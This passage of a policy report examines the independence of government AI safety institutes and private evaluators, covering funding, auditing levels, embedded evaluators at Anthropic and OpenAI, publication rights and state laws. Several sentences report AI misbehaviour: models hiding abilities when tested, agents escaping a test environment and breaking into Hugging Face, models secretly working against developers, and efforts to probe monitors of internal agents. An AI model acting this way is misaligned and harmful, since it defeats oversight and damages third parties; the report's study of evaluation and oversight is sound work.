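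Parliament has raised concerns about both companies and ministers. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a real and growing risk of regulatory capture. It wanted the government to keep using industry's expertise, but with stronger safeguards. Three months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to give the institute access to its models. Rost adds that Parliament has questioned the institute's mandate and independence.

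According to Rost, nothing yet requires the institute to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the press.

Rost also rated UK AISI against six standards from political theory. He judged its accountability "adequate", because it publishes reports and tools, but called its ability to correct an AI system "failing", because it cannot order a change or stop a release. He acknowledges that these are one person's judgements. He rated the companies' voluntary commitments higher on correction, since a company can fix its own model. The correction rating therefore measures legal power but not influence. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in 2025 because of the institute's findings, although nobody could have forced it to.

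### What would make an institute harder to control?

The most obvious protection is a law that establishes the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it. Transformer reports that some members have discussed the Energy, State and Defense departments as alternatives. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, but a center there might publish even less.

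A legal basis protects an office better than the people in it. Congress created the post of national cyber director by law in 2021, but the president could still replace Cairncross. A legal basis also doesn't guarantee enough staff. The Food and Drug Administration has strong legal powers over medical devices, but Rost notes that it has lost about 15% of its workforce. A British law would be even weaker in one respect, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal it.

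Fixed terms for directors would address what happened to Burns more directly. A five-year term would outlast a presidential term, and the law could allow dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the job. American courts might reject that limit on dismissal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency in this way, though the center's director has far less power. Congress could instead require written reasons before a dismissal, but this would work only if someone enforced it. Congress already requires such reasons for inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal departments, yet in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without the required notice.

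Money is another way to control an institute. The $20 million in the House bill is a limit on what Congress may provide, so the center would still have to secure its actual budget each year. Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish the center for one unwelcome report. A compulsory levy on developers could do the same, and it would be safer than donations because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a result. The levy would have to follow a fixed formula, because otherwise the government could use the rate to pressure the companies and the institute.

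If developers had to give institutes access to their models, they could no longer punish an institute by withholding the next one. Britain's proposed frontier AI bill would require evaluations, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026, according to Rost. Britain might also struggle to enforce such a law against an American company that released a model only in the United States. Rost also warns that a model able to recognise a test and hide its abilities could defeat a mandatory evaluation as easily as a voluntary one.

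Compulsory testing would also make political control of the center more dangerous. A president who could choose the center's director and order any company to hand over its model could use safety testing against companies he disliked. Protections against political interference should therefore come before the power to demand access, or at least at the same time.

Rules on conflicts of interest could deal with shared staff. An institute could make senior employees sell their shares in AI companies, keep them out of tests of a recent employer's models, and publish the names of those who stepped aside. This could leave a small institute short of testers. If three of its six cyber specialists came from the same developer, only the other three could test that company's models. But if the Commerce Department had published such a rule before it hired Burns, it could have kept him as director and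 had a deputy oversee tests of Anthropic's models. Removing him over his old job would then have been much harder to justify.

The easiest remedy may be to record political instructions. When British ministers want to spend money in a way that their department's most senior official cannot justify, the official can ask for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. An institute could do the same when someone tells it to cancel a test or withhold a report. It could keep dangerous details secret and still disclose who gave the instruction and when. Such a record would have made the 2026 events in Washington much easier to judge.

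### The case for staying voluntary

A serious argument for leaving the institutes without compulsory powers is that voluntary testing can start as soon as both sides agree, whereas laws take years and need further work after they pass. By early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both of the national authorities the AI Act required by that August, according to Rost, and the technical standards had run late. AI models had changed a great deal in the meantime.

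Companies may also share more when they trust the testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A law could require companies to hand over models and documents, but it could hardly make an engineer mention unprompted that one part of a safeguard had always seemed weak. If the institute could fine the company for that weakness, the company's lawyers would probably tell the engineer to say as little as possible.

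Stigler's theory offers some support too, because companies have less reason to capture a body that cannot exclude their competitors. Politicians also have less reason to control a body that cannot block a release.

Under a voluntary approach, a company can stop cooperating when the results matter most, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse a test. Candour depends on the institute having no power to punish developers, but another body could hold that power. In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot penalise them, while a separate agency enforces the safety rules. Governments could similarly let the institutes work with developers in confidence and give a regulator the power to require a minimum level of testing.

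## Could private evaluators and auditors do the work instead?

Private evaluators could take over much of the institutes' testing, and one of them now works inside Anthropic with closer access than any institute has announced. But private evaluators can't normally use classified knowledge. They also depend on developers at least as much as the institutes do, because developers usually choose them, decide what they can see and sometimes pay them.

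### Who pays, and who sets the terms

At first, companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits but made no formal commitments, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Meta took part even though the American center has not announced a testing agreement with the company.

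METR has also criticised a company it depends on. In May 2026 it reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so an evaluator can keep its access after a harsh review. But Anthropic was by then under public pressure to accept outside scrutiny, and another company might have reacted differently.

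Public bodies use some of this work. UK AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish unaided, a measure of the kind METR made popular. Apollo Research worked with UK AISI and others on a 2024 paper about how a developer could argue that its model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

Commercial contractors, such as the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), have a more ordinary relationship with developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes as outside testers. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, which governments can also read.

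Industry bodies mostly produce shared methods. The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, publishes advice on outside assessments and awards grants. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that includes many technology companies, produces AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers from chatbots. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has worked with MLCommons on common safety tests. A public body can use such a test without adopting its sponsors' priorities, as long as it can inspect the questions and the scoring.

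### What an audit would add

An evaluation measures what a system does, whereas an audit checks whether a company's claims about safety are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the leading developers, using confidential information that the public can't see. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyber-attacks;
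- unintended behaviour, including models that pursue the wrong goal;
- theft of models or user data;
- harm that emerges from widespread use, such as addiction to AI.

Private auditors would examine the company's computers and decision-making as well as its models, since a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do. An invented audit of that claim could become stricter at each level:

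- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors look mainly at one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They might test the monitoring software on records that the company selected.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and a view of the whole company. Auditors might choose the records themselves, interview the staff who handle alerts and look for agents that the software misses.
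- AAL-3 leaves fewer of the company's statements unchecked. Auditors might compare the agents' records with independent measurements of computing use.
- AAL-4 should let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to matter. They would need to be sure that the company wasn't running unmonitored agents on computers it had never mentioned.

Auditors therefore need more access at higher levels. This could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

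Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, so replacing the monitoring software would cancel the invented audit's result. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Staff from the evaluation groups METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal. They know which kinds of access matter, but their organisations would gain work if such audits became standard.

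### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

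The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access" too. Six days later Anthropic named its first evaluator, Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year,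 more than twice UK AISI's funding.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator immediately raised the question of independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

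METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR's team of six has company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

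Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's method better than its legal position, because bank examiners work for a public authority and have a right to be there, whereas METR has an agreement with the company it examines.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the tasks:

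- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A second, broader study depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two plan a longer study in early 2027.
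- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to an audit.

These are useful investigations by capable groups, but they fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

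Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an evaluation team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the main restrictions also appear in the evaluators' own announcements. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei saw verifying that developers follow their own rules as a central reason for having embedded evaluators.

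### The right to publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in private, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

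Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

Companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, because an evaluator who works at one developer in March and another in June will carry knowledge between them. But a trade secret can also be the evidence for a safety finding. For example, an unusual training method might have caused a model to learn to hide its mistakes. If the developer removed every description of that method, readers would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without knowing its basis.

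Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where Anthropic cannot veto a report but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

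Apollo has similar protection at OpenAI, which can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rule on information from conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

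Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to this, though the content of its reports will matter more than the terms of the arrangement. Developers may also become more cautious about what they show evaluators, because an honest report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general filed in November, which sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents.

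### Independent verification organisations

Some lawmakers want to create a licensed profession of independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would check whether an AI system met set requirements, and leave regulators, courts or buyers to decide what to do about the result. A November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues is about how to keep IVOs independent of the companies they check.

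Its main proposal is to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that contained risky mortgages. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator could shop around in the same way.

Kalkar and colleagues illustrate their alternative with an AI tutor built on a frontier model. Under their scheme, an evaluation would run roughly as follows:

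1. A designation body licenses IVOs for particular kinds of work. Here it would need one that understands both AI and education.
2. Companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator chooses and pays the IVO. The tutor's maker can object to a documented conflict of interest but cannot pick a replacement.
3. The IVO writes down its questions and the evidence it needs before testing. If the company refuses to provide something, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
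4. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The company can fix problems and ask for another test.
5. The company and the designation body receive the full report. Schools and parents get the findings relevant to them, and everyone else gets a short statement of the result and its limits.

The IVO's fee would not depend on the result or rise with the number of faults it found. The IVO could not sell the company advice on fixing those faults, and staff with shares in the company would have to recuse themselves. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would stop a company from passing by withholding documents.

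This plan handles funding well, but it would give the public less detail than METR can already publish about Anthropic. It also requires several institutions that don't exist yet. A fund alone would not create more experts either. Evaluators and developers' staff come from the same small professional circle, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that people with similar training and ideas will overlook the same problems. They want teams to include specialists in fields where people use AI, such as education. Some of the authors work for evaluation organisations, so they too have an interest in how the market develops.

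### State laws and the White House accord

American states have begun to write parts of this into law. The table shows the situation as of autumn 2026, and its descriptions of the state laws come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate qualified IVOs, but requires no developer to use one | IVOs need the designation by 2028 |
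| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Makes AI auditors register with the state | Registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Commits the companies that signed it to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |

California will check evaluators, but no one will have to hire them. Illinois will require audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developer, but it doesn't name a body to license them. Because the developer hires the auditor, it can probably choose the firm it expects to be most lenient. Developers could combine the two approaches by using California's designated independent verification organizations (IVOs) for their Illinois audits, though neither state requires this.

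The Illinois audit may also be narrower than the kind Brundage and colleagues want. It covers compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, so it might not reveal a serious problem that neither the law nor the framework mentions.

The accord produced results much sooner. OpenAI announced its four agreements seven weeks after the signing and said they supported its commitments under the accord. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company can easily keep a vague promise, and outsiders then have less leverage to demand the stronger one.

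Two proposals in Congress would give the American center a part in this system. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the center license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to have IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department assess them every six months. Neither had become law by October.

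Companies are trying to shape the legislation too. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that a threshold like this leaves out most of the harm AI already does.

### Which work suits whom?

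Classified knowledge about weapons and attackers gives governments their clearest advantage. A private evaluator could hire people with security clearance, but a government would still have to decide what to share with them. Governments have no similar advantage in finding out how a company trains its models or responds to alarms. METR's team, for example, can ask Anthropic's engineers about these things in person.

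Private organisations can also pay more and hire faster, because civil service salary limits and recruitment rules don't apply to them. This helps the field only if it attracts new people. If Faculty used some of its new money to hire UK AISI's best testers, the number of evaluators would stay the same and the government would lose expertise it needs to check Faculty's work.

Private evaluators and government institutes can both move quickly when the developer agrees. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI was just as quick with Mythos. Compulsory private audits will take much longer to arrive, since those in Illinois don't begin until 2028.

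Accountability is harder to compare. A legislature can question an institute's director and cut its budget, while a non-profit answers to its board and donors, and a contractor to its owners and clients. But the White House would have found it harder to stop METR from publishing than to stop the American center. Private evaluators are more vulnerable to pressure from companies, and public ones to pressure from politicians, so with both, the same pressure is less likely to suppress every report.

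Taxpayers fund the institutes, donors fund much of the non-profit work, and developers pay their contractors. Developers profit from the models and create the risks, so there is a good case for making them pay. Until they are required to pay into a fund, donors are a safer source of money than developers, though donors have their own priorities and can stop giving.

These differences suggest a division of labour. Private evaluators are better suited to spending months inside a developer, watching training and checking whether staff follow the company's safety rules. Specialist firms can test finished products in hospitals, banks or schools. Institutes should keep the tests that need classified information, and those that nobody will pay a private firm to run, such as tests of open models from abroad.

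Institutes could also test the evaluators. For example, an institute could plant ten known faults in a model and give it to three private firms. If one firm found nine and another found three, buyers and lawmakers would have evidence about the firms' skill that they couldn't get from reputation alone. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this kind of proficiency testing, which forensic laboratories already use. They also suggest NIST as one of the bodies that could check whether the evaluation methods work.

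That would make it awkward for an institute to license evaluators as well. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses IVOs should not run evaluations itself, yet under the June draft the American center would license firms while continuing to test the same developers' models. If a firm's results contradicted the center's, the center would have to judge a dispute it was part of. Congress could avoid this by having a separate office license firms and leaving the center to test models and methods.
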